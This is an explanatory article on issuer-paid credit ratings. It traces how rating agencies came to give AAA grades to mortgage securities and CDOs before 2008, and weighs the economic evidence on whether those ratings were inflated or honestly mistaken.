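# Issuer-paid credit ratings as a case of conflicted expert certification

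## What a credit rating is, who pays for it, and what failed by 2008

A credit rating is a published opinion, expressed as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Private companies called credit rating agencies produce most ratings. Three American firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98 percent of all ratings by some accounts. Since the 1970s the sellers of debt, not the buyers, have paid for most ratings. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to tens of thousands of securities built on American home loans, and then downgraded most of them. Two official inquiries documented the failure, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

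A rating agency is a kind of certifier, an expert whose published judgment others rely on because they cannot check for themselves. The issuer is the company, government or specially created trust that borrows money by selling a debt security such as a bond. The relying party is whoever acts on the certificate. For a rating, this is primarily the investor who buys the bond, but bank regulators have also used ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold, and the public relies on them indirectly through its pension funds. Company auditors are in much the same position as raters, as are the outside evaluators whom AI developers pay or allow to vouch for the safety of their systems.

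### What a rating claims

S&P and Fitch grade debt from AAA, the highest rating, down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to the C grades and default. Moody's uses a similar scale with slightly different letters (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa). Debt rated BBB or better is "investment grade", and anything lower is called junk.

A credit rating is mainly a claim about how likely a debt is to default compared with other debts. AA debt is meant to be less likely to default than A debt, and AAA debt the least likely of all. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, delivered at a hearing on the agencies, Levin (2010), the subcommittee's chairman, put the historical expected loss at less than 0.05 percent on AAA investments and under 1 percent on BBB investments. Expected loss here means the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default.

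The agencies also claimed that a letter grade meant the same thing everywhere. In 2007 S&P described its ratings as "a uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments" (quoted in Pagano and Volpin 2009, *Credit Ratings Failures*). If so, a buyer could assume that a AAA mortgage security was as safe as a AAA company's bonds without knowing much about mortgages.

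An investor cannot quickly test whether a credit rating is accurate. A single default is weak evidence against a AAA rating, because even AAA debt has a very small chance of default. Judging a rater's accuracy takes many ratings and several years, and by then the investor has already bought.

### From a book for investors to a fee from issuers

In April 1909 John Moody, a publisher of financial manuals, began selling a book that gave letter grades to most of the listed railroad bonds in the United States. He charged the railroads nothing and sold the book to investors. This was an early form of investor-pays, in which the users of ratings pay for them, usually by subscription. No law or regulation referred to the grades, and investors had no advance notice of them.

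In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) used Moody's 1909 ratings to test whether ratings give investors new information. This is hard to test with modern data, because a downgrade may lower a bond's price simply by putting it off limits to investors whose rules forbid low-rated debt. No such rules existed in 1909. The economists compared railroad bonds that Moody had given the same grade. For some, that grade was worse than the market had implied beforehand, judging by their yields (the return investors demanded for holding them). After publication, yields on those bonds rose by 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the rest, or about 3 to 5 percent of the average yield. The effect was modest, but it shows that Moody's grades lowered investors' opinion of those bonds.

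The study also looked at bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell a bond. Spreads widen when traders fear that the other side knows more than they do. Simply comparing rated and unrated bonds would be misleading, since Moody tended to rate the better ones. But Moody rated all the bonds of any railroad that had at least some high-quality ones, so a number of obscure bonds were rated only because the same railroad had issued better ones. The study used this practice to isolate the effect of a rating and found that it narrowed the spread substantially. Where leading investment bankers sat on a railroad's board, a bad surprise hardly moved its yields, perhaps because investors already trusted those bankers to watch the management.

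The result is odd because anyone with the published accounts could largely have reproduced Moody's grades. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a simple letter grade helped less expert investors use information that was public but laborious to digest. They caution that a third party can move a market and still turn out to be wrong.

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the seller of a debt security pays for its rating. The four-year gap between the two firms later let economists measure how the change affected ratings. Nobody has established for certain why the firms switched. One explanation is that photocopiers let investors cheaply copy and share rating manuals, so fewer of them had to buy one. The reasoning is sound, since published information is always hard to charge for, but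 office copiers had been spreading since about 1960, so it doesn't explain why the firms switched when they did.

The date fits better with the failure of the Penn Central railroad, which went bankrupt in June 1970 and defaulted on short-term notes that many holders had thought safe. Nervous investors wanted reassurance, and issuers became willing to pay for it. Another explanation is regulation. Since the 1930s, American rules had used ratings to limit what banks could hold, so an issuer that wanted to sell to banks needed a rating, and a rater could charge for it. Pagano and Volpin point out that issuer payment arrived at the same time as new rules that depended on ratings. However, the best known of those rules dates from 1975, after both firms had switched. Regulation is therefore a better explanation of why issuer payment lasted than of how it began. The three accounts are compatible.

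Under the 1975 rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, let brokerage firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds than against others. To exclude raters who would sell AAA grades to anybody, the SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, and gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch that status from the outset. Other regulators then used the category in their own rules. From then on, a rating from one of these firms had some value to the issuer regardless of how informative it was.

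### How home loans became AAA securities

For most of their history, the agencies rated companies and governments. The ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008 were of structured products, which are securities whose payments come from a pool of loans or bonds. A simple example is the residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), whose pool is made up of home loans.

Pagano and Volpin describe a real example. A large subprime lender (one that lends to people with weak credit histories) made 3,949 home loans totaling $881 million, an average of about $223,000 each. The investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the loans and sold them to a trust named GSAMP-Trust 2006-NC2, a legal entity that existed only to hold them. The trust raised the money to buy the loans by selling securities to investors, who then received the homeowners' monthly payments through the trust.

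The trust divided its securities into slices called tranches. Every tranche has a claim on the same pool of mortgages, and they differ only in their place in the payment order. Money coming in goes to the top tranche first, then to the next, and so on down, an arrangement called a waterfall. When homeowners stop paying, the bottom tranche takes the losses first, and the one above it loses nothing until the bottom one has lost everything. In the Goldman deal, the first five tranches, almost 80 percent of the total, carried AAA ratings, though every loan behind them was subprime.

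Much of a mortgage pool could plausibly be rated AAA because the lower tranches absorbed losses first. Suppose the AAA tranches make up 80 percent of a pool, and the sale of a foreclosed house recovers half of what the borrower owed. Each default then costs the pool half the loan, so the lower tranches can absorb all the losses until 40 percent of the loans have defaulted (40 percent times one half is 20 percent). Most people in 2005 would have thought defaults on that scale very unlikely. But the protection depends on accurate estimates of how many borrowers will default and how much a repossessed house will sell for. When house prices fall, more borrowers default and repossessed houses sell for less.

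Few buyers checked the loans for themselves. The prospectus for the Goldman deal ran to 555 pages, but only about 20 described the loans, and those gave just summary statistics, such as an average credit score of 626, an average loan of about 80 percent of the home's value, and 38 percent of the loans secured by homes in California. Only 52 percent of the loans had full documentation of the borrower's income and assets. Specialist firms sold data on individual loans, but a subscription cost over $1 million a year and the data took skill to use. Most investors saw no reason to pay that much to repeat work that the rating agencies were supposed to have done.

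The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks repackaged them into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a structured product whose pool consists of bonds or of tranches from other structured products. A bank might gather the BBB tranches of 100 different RMBS, put them in a new trust, and divide the payments from that trust into tranches again, with a new AAA slice at the top. Lynch (2009) notes in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* that some CDOs drew on as many as 200 mortgage securities, each with perhaps thousands of loans behind it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission credited the CDO with transforming the mortgage market because it created new demand for the tranches that ordinary investors did not want. Banks also built "synthetic" CDOs, which owned no mortgage securities but paid out according to how certain named ones performed.

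Making AAA debt out of BBB debt depends on the BBB pieces not failing together. Suppose each BBB tranche bears its own pool's losses between 5 and 7 percent, so that it is worthless once the pool loses 7 percent. If a few of the 100 pools behind a CDO lose that much for local reasons, the CDO loses a few of its holdings and its top tranche is untouched. If house prices fall across the whole country, most of the pools may pass 7 percent at about the same time, leaving the CDO with almost nothing to pay even its AAA holders. The RMBS tranches above BBB might still be intact. The AAA tranche of such a CDO was therefore far more exposed to a national fall in house prices than the AAA tranche of an ordinary RMBS, though both had the same rating.

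Pagano and Volpin put the combined yearly issuance of subprime mortgage securities and CDOs at $100 billion in 2001 and more than $1 trillion in 2006. They doubt the market could have grown this much without ratings, because many of the large institutions it needed as buyers could hold only rated debt.

### Who hired the rater

The formal issuer of an RMBS or CDO was a trust, which had no staff and made no decisions. The investment bank that arranged the deal did the issuer's work. It bought the loans, set the boundaries between the tranches, chose the rating agencies, dealt with their analysts and sold the securities, earning large fees when the sale went through.

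An agency also normally collected its full fee only if it issued the rating and the securities went to market. If the bank dropped the deal or took it elsewhere, the agency got at most a smaller fee for the work it had done. The banks were more frequent customers than ordinary companies. A manufacturer might sell bonds every few years, while a large arranging bank brought one mortgage deal after another.

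Structured products also differed from companies in that they could still be redesigned when an agency assessed them, whereas a company can't quickly change its debts or factories. Pagano and Volpin describe how an arranger could ask an agency what rating a proposed security would get, and even how to alter it so that it would just reach the desired rating. They expect securities designed this way to cluster at the weak end of each grade, which would make the average AAA tranche riskier than its rating implies, even if each one met the standard.

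By 2006, structured products brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue, against 32 percent from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. The combined annual revenue of the three big agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and Levin attributed most of the increase to complex structured products.

### The record of the AAA ratings

Pagano and Volpin quote Lloyd Blankfein, Goldman Sachs's chief executive, as saying that in January 2008 the world had 12 AAA-rated companies and 64,000 AAA-rated structured products. About 60 percent of structured products worldwide were AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues. These figures are weaker evidence of bad rating than they look, and the securities' performance is a better test. Arrangers designed tranches to be AAA by placing other tranches beneath them, which no company does with its whole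 business. A single deal could also add several AAA products to the count, as the Goldman trust did with five.

Several bodies counted rated securities, but each count covers something different. A statement at the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's June 2010 hearing, printed in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, covered only Moody's ratings and put the number of RMBS it rated AAA from 2000 through 2007 at 42,625. In 2006 the firm rated 9,029 mortgage securities AAA, more than 30 for every working day. Levin's figures cover AAA securities from the worst parts of the mortgage market and show how many had fallen to junk by February 2010. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) covers every type of structured product that Moody's rated.

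| Securities | What the agencies did later | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 ($869 billion) | Downgraded 83 percent | HuffPost |
| AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2006 | Cut 93 percent to junk | Levin |
| AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2007 | Cut 91 percent to junk | Levin |
| Securities from 2006 and 2007 backed by option ARMs (loans that let the borrower pay so little that the debt grows) | Cut 97 percent to junk | Levin |
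| All structured tranches rated by Moody's | Downgraded 36,346 in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them AAA | Benmelech and Dlugosz |

The share of securities downgraded at all in one group, 83 percent, is lower than the share that fell to junk in the other, 93 percent, because the first group was larger and included mortgage securities of every kind, even the sounder ones. The junk figures are more damning because a fall from AAA to AA is a small correction, whereas a fall from AAA to junk takes a security from the safest grade to below the lowest rating at which many pension funds may hold it.

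The downgrades also came quickly. In April 2007 Moody's and S&P both gave AAA ratings to the top four tranches of a CDO named Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, and both downgraded it within six months. In July 2007 the two firms announced downgrades of hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within days of each other. Moody's began downgrading more than $10 billion of CDOs that October. On January 30, 2008, S&P took action on over 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities. Buyers disappeared, leaving banks, pension funds and others with securities they could not sell.

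In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee judged that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, immediately triggered the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said the collapse of the housing bubble set it off. These views can be reconciled, since falling house prices produced the losses and the downgrades revealed to everyone at once where some of them lay. The shock was so great because so many holders had never assessed the securities themselves. In the commission's words, major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk". The chief executive of Citigroup, one of the world's largest banks, told the commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

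A downgrade is a rater's revised opinion, so the figures above do not measure how much money AAA investors finally lost. Judging by the cost of insuring them against default, AAA mortgage securities lost 70 percent of their value between January 2007 and December 2008, but prices in a panic also reflect fear and a shortage of buyers. The number of downgrades does not show why the first ratings were wrong either. An agency could have ended up with the same number whether it had honestly misjudged the housing market or loosened its standards to please a client.

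## Inflated ratings and honest mistakes

A rating error is a wrong rating caused by faulty data or a faulty model, not by favor to the issuer. Rating inflation is a rating higher than the agency's own evidence and methods support. In *The Debasement of Ratings* (2009), the economist Charles Calomiris made nearly the same distinction between low-quality ratings, which rest on flawed measures of risk, and inflated ratings, which understate risk on purpose.

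Investors can sometimes correct for inflated ratings. If an agency measures risk correctly but assigns grades one step too high, a buyer who knows this can read every AAA as AA. That correction is impossible when the measurement itself is wrong, because the buyer doesn't know how large the mistake is or which securities it affects. Calomiris gives an example of inflation that investors could correct for. Moody's published figures that put the five-year chance of default as of December 2005 at 20 percent for CDO tranches rated Baa and 2 percent for corporate bonds with the same grade. Anyone who looked up these figures could see that the CDO tranches were ten times as likely to default as the bonds.

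An agency might also build a bad model on purpose, or keep one it knows is bad. Calomiris thinks this happened with subprime mortgages. It counts as inflation under the definition above, since people at the agency had evidence for a lower grade, but to outsiders it looks just like error.

Like the downgrades, a wave of defaults can't show which of these occurred. The AAA securities that failed all depended on the American housing market, so their joint failure is closer to one unlucky event than to thousands, and it doesn't show what the analysts believed. Thousands of AAA failures would be strong evidence of bad ratings if the securities had been exposed to unrelated risks.

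### Two bonds and an assumption

A small example shows how much can depend on one assumption. An issuer pools two $1 bonds and sells two $1 tranches of the pool. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and a bond that defaults pays nothing. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche takes the second dollar, so it fails only if both do.

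If the defaults are independent, meaning that one bond's default doesn't change the chance of the other's, the chance that both default is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. The senior tranche is then a tenth as likely to fail as either bond behind it. The junior tranche survives only if both bonds pay, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so it fails 19 percent of the time. If the defaults always coincide, either both bonds pay or neither does. Each tranche then fails 10 percent of the time, and the senior tranche is no safer than the bonds.

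A CDO repeats the procedure by combining the junior tranches from two such pools into a new pool and selling a new senior tranche that fails only if both junior tranches fail. If all four bonds are independent, the probability of this is 19 percent of 19 percent, or 3.61 percent. If the four bonds always default together, the probability is 10 percent.

| Security | Chance of failure if defaults are independent | Chance of failure if defaults coincide |
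|---|---|---|
| One bond | 10% | 10% |
| Senior tranche | 1% | 10% |
| Junior tranche | 19% | 10% |
| New senior tranche, built on two junior tranches | 3.61% | 10% |

Real defaults fall somewhere between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between the two bonds' defaults, running from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together), the chance that both default is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If an agency gives its top grade to anything with no more than a 2 percent chance of failing, the first senior tranche gets that grade as long as the correlation is below about 0.11. At a correlation of 0.2, its chance of failing is 2.8 percent, which is too high for the top grade.

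Two analysts could both assume a default correlation of zero for different reasons. One has studied ten years of rising house prices, in which the few defaults came from unconnected divorces and lost jobs, and believes that defaults are independent. The other suspects that the correlation is about 0.2 but knows that the bank will go to a competitor if the tranche doesn't get the top rating. Both calculate a risk of 1 percent and publish a AAA rating. If house prices then fall and both bonds default, investors in each lose the same amount.

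A mistake about the risk of the bonds themselves also grows in the tranches. If each bond's true risk is 20 percent, the senior tranche's risk rises from 1 to 4 percent and the new senior tranche's from 3.61 to 12.96 percent, even if all defaults are independent. Again, the numbers would be the same whether the analyst had misjudged the bonds or had chosen a figure to suit the client.

An outsider needs to know more than the rating and the result to tell an inflated rating from an honest mistake. Inflation is more likely if the agency's own model supported a lower grade, if colleagues with no client to please assumed a higher correlation, or if the agency relaxed its standards while known risks were growing. Economists have looked for all three signs, and investigators have read the analysts' messages.

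### Ratings above the agency's own model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 through 2007 with the output of the rating agency's own model. Their data came from one of the three big agencies, which they do not name.

The comparison depends on how an agency decides the size of a AAA tranche. The agency uses a model to simulate the CDO's pool thousands of times and find the level of loss that the pool should exceed no more often than a AAA security may default. At Fitch, for instance, a AAA CDO tranche could have at most a 0.08 percent chance of default over seven years. If the pool has a 0.08 percent chance of losing more than 30 percent of its value, the model supports a AAA rating for the other 70 percent. The agency then separately checks whether incoming payments would cover each tranche under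 various interest rates, recovery rates and timings of default.

On average, the model supported AAA ratings for 63.4 percent of a CDO, and the agency gave them to 75.5 percent. Griffin and Tang call the difference of 12.1 percentage points an adjustment. It was upward for 84 percent of the CDOs. It was largest in the fifth of CDOs with the least model support, where the model supported 42.6 percent AAA and the agency added 26.8 points. In the fifth with the most support, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, AAA tranches were fairly similar in size even when the pools beneath them were very different.

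An adjustment does not prove that a rating was inflated. The agencies had always said that a committee decides a rating, and a committee might know of an experienced manager, an insurance contract or a line of credit that the model left out. Griffin and Tang tested such features and found that they explained very little of the adjustments. Overcollateralization, which means holding assets worth more than the debt issued against them, was even associated with smaller adjustments, though extra assets should justify a larger AAA tranche.

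CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more severe downgrades by July 2009. If the committees had used good private knowledge, the CDOs they favored should have held up at least as well as the others. The economists concede that some unmeasured feature could still explain the adjustments, and a committee can also make an honest mistake. But whatever the motive, the departures from the model made the ratings less accurate.

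The same data showed a second discrepancy, between the agency's published limit on the chance of default at each grade and the figure it actually used. In the *Journal of Finance* version, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's AA standard. The effect on tranche size was small, about 2.7 percentage points, but together with the adjustments it left the average AAA tranche with only the protection appropriate to a BBB rating. The 2009 draft put the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

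Around April 1, 2007, the agency began applying its published standard to new CDOs. It kept using the looser one when it later reviewed older CDOs, and the economists found no announcement of a change. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because someone who discovers one would normally correct the old cases too. Other details fit carelessness better. For tranches rated BBB and below, the agency had been stricter than its published standard, although these made up only about 5 percent of the rated money. Also, 27 quite different CDOs had identical simulated default rates at each of 19 grades, which should be nearly impossible.

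This comparison takes the model's assumptions as given. If they were too optimistic, 63.4 percent was also too high. In a 2011 companion paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang therefore examined the assumptions. At one agency, the team that assigned a CDO's first rating dealt with the bank arranging the deal. A surveillance team then monitored the CDO using the same model, but had no deal to win. Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' figures for 355 CDOs on which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the first rating.

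The surveillance team assumed a higher correlation for 58.6 percent of the CDOs and a lower one for 38.9 percent. It also judged the pool at least one notch worse for 36.8 percent of the CDOs and at least one notch better for 9.9 percent. (A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, such as from A to A-.) The differences remained for pools that were already complete at the first rating, and for CDOs from before 2007, so changing collateral and the collapsing market don't account for them. The more the surveillance team had raised the correlation, the worse the later downgrades were.

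The average gap between the teams was modest. A AAA tranche had to be able to withstand a loss of 32.5 percent of the pool on the first team's assumptions and about 34 percent on the surveillance team's. But many AAA tranches had barely qualified. On the surveillance team's figures, 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test, and the agency seems to have done nothing about it. An honest difference of opinion could explain why the two teams made different assumptions, but not why the agency would ignore the less convenient result after its own staff had calculated it.

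### Mortgage ratings as the loans got worse

CDOs were built largely from securities the agencies had already rated, so the ratings of the mortgage securities themselves need a separate test. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals issued from 2001 through 2007 and backed by about 12.1 million loans. Alt-A borrowers had better credit histories than subprime borrowers but often supplied little proof of income.

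They measured strictness by subordination, the share of a deal that ranks below the AAA tranches. If $850 million of a $1 billion deal is AAA, subordination is 15 percent. For the same loans, more subordination means a more cautious rating. The average subprime deal had about 17.6 percent subordination.

Hindsight is the main danger in a study like this, because anyone who knows that house prices fell can build a model that "predicts" trouble. The economists therefore re-estimated their default model for each half-year's deals, using only data available three months before that period began. They also kept to a simple kind of model and to loan features the agencies used.

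Deals with riskier loans generally had more subordination, as they should, which suggests that the ratings had some value. Standards also did not slip steadily, since the agencies became stricter from 2001 to the end of 2004. Between the start of 2005 and the middle of 2007, however, the loans grew riskier and subordination hardly moved. Adjusted for loan risk, subordination fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. Slowing house-price growth accounted for about half of that drop, and worsening loans for most of the rest.

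Ashcraft and colleagues consider several explanations for the decline. The agencies may have deliberately ignored short-term swings in house prices, as they tried to do with corporate ratings, but the decline remains even with house-price growth held fixed. They may have reacted late because low early defaults on the loans of 2003 to 2005 had reassured them, which would be an honest error. Or they may have relaxed their standards because so much business was on offer, since the decline coincided with the peak in new deals. Ashcraft and colleagues do not settle the matter, and they acknowledge that theories of greed in a boom don't obviously explain the tightening before 2005.

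Their findings on undocumented loans suggest flawed methods more than deliberate inflation. Deals with many loans that lacked full proof of income and assets did worse than their ratings implied, and worse than other risky deals. This happened with every year's deals from 2001 on, even when the agencies were becoming stricter. If the agencies had inflated ratings only at the market's peak, the effect would not have appeared so early, though it was larger for subprime deals issued during the peak. Inflation remains possible because opaque loans are also the easiest to overrate on purpose.

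### What the analysts wrote

Messages between employees can reveal intent in a way that statistics cannot, but investigators publish the worst ones. The SEC examined more than two million emails in its 2008 inquiry, and Griffin and Tang observe that the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". She knew that the rating went beyond what the model could support, which is close to the definition of rating inflation, but this was a single remark about one deal.

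Ashcraft and colleagues quote an S&P email from the Senate's exhibits about the firm's general practice. Its writer thought it might be "too much of a stretch" to say that S&P complied with its published methods, because those methods were detailed and prescriptive while its actual approach to structured products was flexible and subjective. Flexibility isn't dishonest in itself, but investors who read the published methods would have misunderstood how S&P reached its ratings.

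The delay of a new model is stronger evidence. S&P rated mortgage deals with a model named LEVELS. Frank Raiter, who had run the firm's residential mortgage ratings, told the Senate subcommittee that S&P repeatedly postponed a new version in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it. The new version used more recent default histories and a larger sample of loans. In his opinion, it would have required so much more protection that many of the riskiest deals would have become unprofitable. If he is right, S&P's use of the old model stopped being an honest mistake once people at the firm saw the new results.

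Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, quote the Senate subcommittee's list of causes of inaccurate ratings: models without relevant data on mortgage performance, unclear and subjective criteria, a failure to apply updated models to deals already rated, and too few staff "despite record revenues". Most of this is neglect. An agency that saves money on its work can get a rating wrong without anyone lying. In the economists' theoretical model, an agency must put in effort to learn about a project, and nobody else can observe how much it puts in. This can give the agency an incentive to do too little, which makes its ratings inaccurate even though it reports exactly what it finds.

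Kashyap and Kovrijnykh quote the Justice Department's 2013 complaint against S&P, which alleged that the firm had issued inflated ratings on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of CDOs out of a "desire to increase market share and profits". The case ended in a settlement. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, had told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm compromised its standards to please issuers.

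### Could the agencies have foreseen it?

The agencies' main defense is that almost nobody expected house prices to fall so far nationwide, and that the data behind their models included no comparable fall. Sharma later testified that S&P had assumed some decline, based on records going back to the Great Depression, but far less than occurred. A Moody's executive, Michael Kanef, told the Senate that the firm had raised its loss expectations and the protection it required by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006, and had warned publicly about weakening loans.

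Independent evidence supports this defense. The default model that Ashcraft and colleagues built, with no client to satisfy, also predicted far fewer defaults for the last deals than occurred. They cite other research in which similar models did reasonably well once the researchers entered the house prices that actually followed. The models therefore had the relation between prices and defaults roughly right, but the price forecasts were wrong. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) uses simulations to show that badly specified models and short data histories can explain part of the mispricing of CDOs.

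Calomiris replies that the agencies chose to look at too little history. By his account, subprime models projected house prices from about ten years of data. The only recession in that period was in 2001, when house prices rose strongly, whereas in earlier recessions they had usually flattened or fallen. The agencies did not need to predict a national collapse to see that one unusual recession was a poor guide.

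He makes the same argument about undocumented loans. The models treated a borrower with a credit score of 600 and no proof of income as roughly equal to one with the same score and full documentation. But borrowers know about a lost job, an illness or a coming divorce before their credit scores drop, so a lender that asks only for the score attracts people whose scores are about to fall. The mortgage company Freddie Mac had called such loans dangerous and dropped them in 1990. In April 2004, one of its risk managers, David Andrukonis, reminded his superiors of this and warned that rising prices were less likely than before to rescue the loans. Darcy reports in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* that the share of subprime borrowers who could not verify their income, employment or other credit data rose from 28.5 percent in 2001 to nearly 51 percent in 2006.

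The honest-mistake defense is weakest for the final year of the boom. In December 2006 Fitch noted that it had downgraded more subprime securities between July and October than in any earlier four-month period, and it expected late payments to rise by at least another 50 percent over the following year. Yet Calomiris finds no significant change in the agencies' assumptions or subprime ratings until mid-2007. If an agency ignored its own published forecast when it gave a AAA rating, that rating is hard to call an honest mistake.

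However, an assumption can be unreasonable without being deliberately wrong, and the case for deliberate error is weaker. The banks that built these securities kept large amounts of the risk, which suggests that many insiders believed the numbers. Calomiris answers that asset managers were risking other people's money and wanted ratings that would excuse them later. He also believes that sophisticated buyers understood that the assumptions were weak, but prices suggest that many buyers did not. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) reports preliminary results showing that differences in ratings moved prices much more than they predicted defaults.

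### Right order, wrong level

Another defense is that the ratings did their main job, ranking securities by risk, even though many AAA securities failed. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, looked at RMBS and CDOs that carried ratings from Moody's and S&P in 2006. Those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. Mandel argues that because nobody can predict how deep a crisis will be, it is fair to expect agencies only to rank risks within a sector.

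Ratings can rank securities correctly and still all be too high. Suppose that three securities have true default risks of 5, 15 and 40 percent, and an agency grades them AAA, A and BBB. The order is correct, but an investor who bought the AAA security expecting a risk close to zero has been badly misled. Raising every rating by the same number of grades would inflate them all without changing their order.

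Within a single deal, the ranking is also nearly automatic. Losses reach a senior tranche last, so it can never be riskier than the tranches below it, and a person who knew nothing about mortgages could rank the tranches correctly by reading the contract. In the two-bond example, no assumption about correlation could reverse the order.

Ranking deals against each other takes more skill, and the agencies had some success at it. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with more subordination tended to have higher early defaults. But their simple model almost always predicted differences in early defaults better than the ratings did, even though the agencies had more information.

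The agencies had also promised that their ratings indicated a level of risk, not just a ranking. Darcy notes that Moody's, like S&P, tied its structured ratings to its corporate scale. Bank capital rules relied on that level of risk, and the fact that AA securities were even worse did not make a bank holding AAA securities any safer.

A related defense is that AAA holders lost little money in the end. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig's calculation that AAA subprime mortgage securities had lost an average of only 0.42 percent of principal by December 2013, compared with 2.2 percent for AAA securities built on prime loans. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), a summary of their research, presents the findings as a reason to doubt that the raters' failure to recognize mortgage risk set off the crisis.

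The small loss is important evidence against the belief that these securities were nearly worthless, but it does not quite show that the ratings were accurate. A loss of 0.42 percent is more than eight times the historical expected loss on AAA investments, and an average can hide much worse results for the last deals of the boom. The figure also excludes CDOs, where both the modeling problem and the evidence of inflation were greater.

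### How much each explanation can bear

The mistaken house-price forecast can explain most of what went wrong with the ratings of mortgage securities. It explains why so many of the securities failed at once and why economists with no stake in the deals also predicted too few defaults. It can't explain why the agencies didn't ask for more protection in 2005 and 2006 as the loans visibly got worse. Slow reaction, neglect and a wish to keep the business would each have had that effect, and the deal data don't show which were responsible.

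The agency's own model and files show that it rated the CDOs above its published standards, at least at the one firm that Griffin and Tang studied. With 75.5 percent of a CDO rated AAA, the lower tranches could absorb losses of 24.5 percent of the pool, leaving aside any other protection. Without the adjustments, 63.4 percent would have been rated AAA, and the lower tranches could have absorbed losses of 36.6 percent. The adjustments therefore exposed the AAA tranche to many moderate losses that the lower tranches would otherwise have absorbed. Where a pool of BBB mortgage tranches lost nearly everything, however, the smaller AAA tranche would have failed too.

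Comparing types of CDO also shows that inflation can explain only part of the downgrades. In Griffin and Tang's data, CDOs built on corporate loans received an average upward adjustment of 16 points, and about 30 percent of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by July 2009. CDOs built mostly on mortgage securities received an average of only 8.1 points, yet 78.6 percent of their AAA tranches had been downgraded. Larger adjustments did predict worse downgrades among CDOs of the same type, but the difference between types came mainly from the mortgages and the mistaken mortgage ratings used as inputs to the CDO models.

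## What payment by the issuer does to ratings

The mortgage boom is a poor setting for measuring how payment affects ratings. Issuers or their banks paid all three big agencies throughout it, while house prices, lending standards and the securities themselves were also changing. Economists have therefore looked for settings in which the payer, or the amount paid, changed for only one of two agencies rating the same bonds. The other agency's ratings give an idea of how the first agency's ratings would have moved without that change.

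### S&P starts charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings four years before S&P did so in July 1974. In between, companies paid for Moody's ratings and investors paid for S&P's, often on the same bond. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two firms' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 through 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

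S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full grade, say from A to AA, and leaving the others unchanged. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the yield by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. A recession or a general change in the quality of corporate bonds would also have affected Moody's ratings, so neither can explain why the gap between the two agencies' ratings closed. S&P's ratings also rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds likely to bring in larger fees and for bonds of weaker credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

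The comparison doesn't establish which firm's ratings were right before 1974, so S&P's higher ratings may have been a correction for earlier strictness. The sample also begins after Moody's switched to issuer payment, so it can't be used to tell whether Moody's raised its ratings in 1970.

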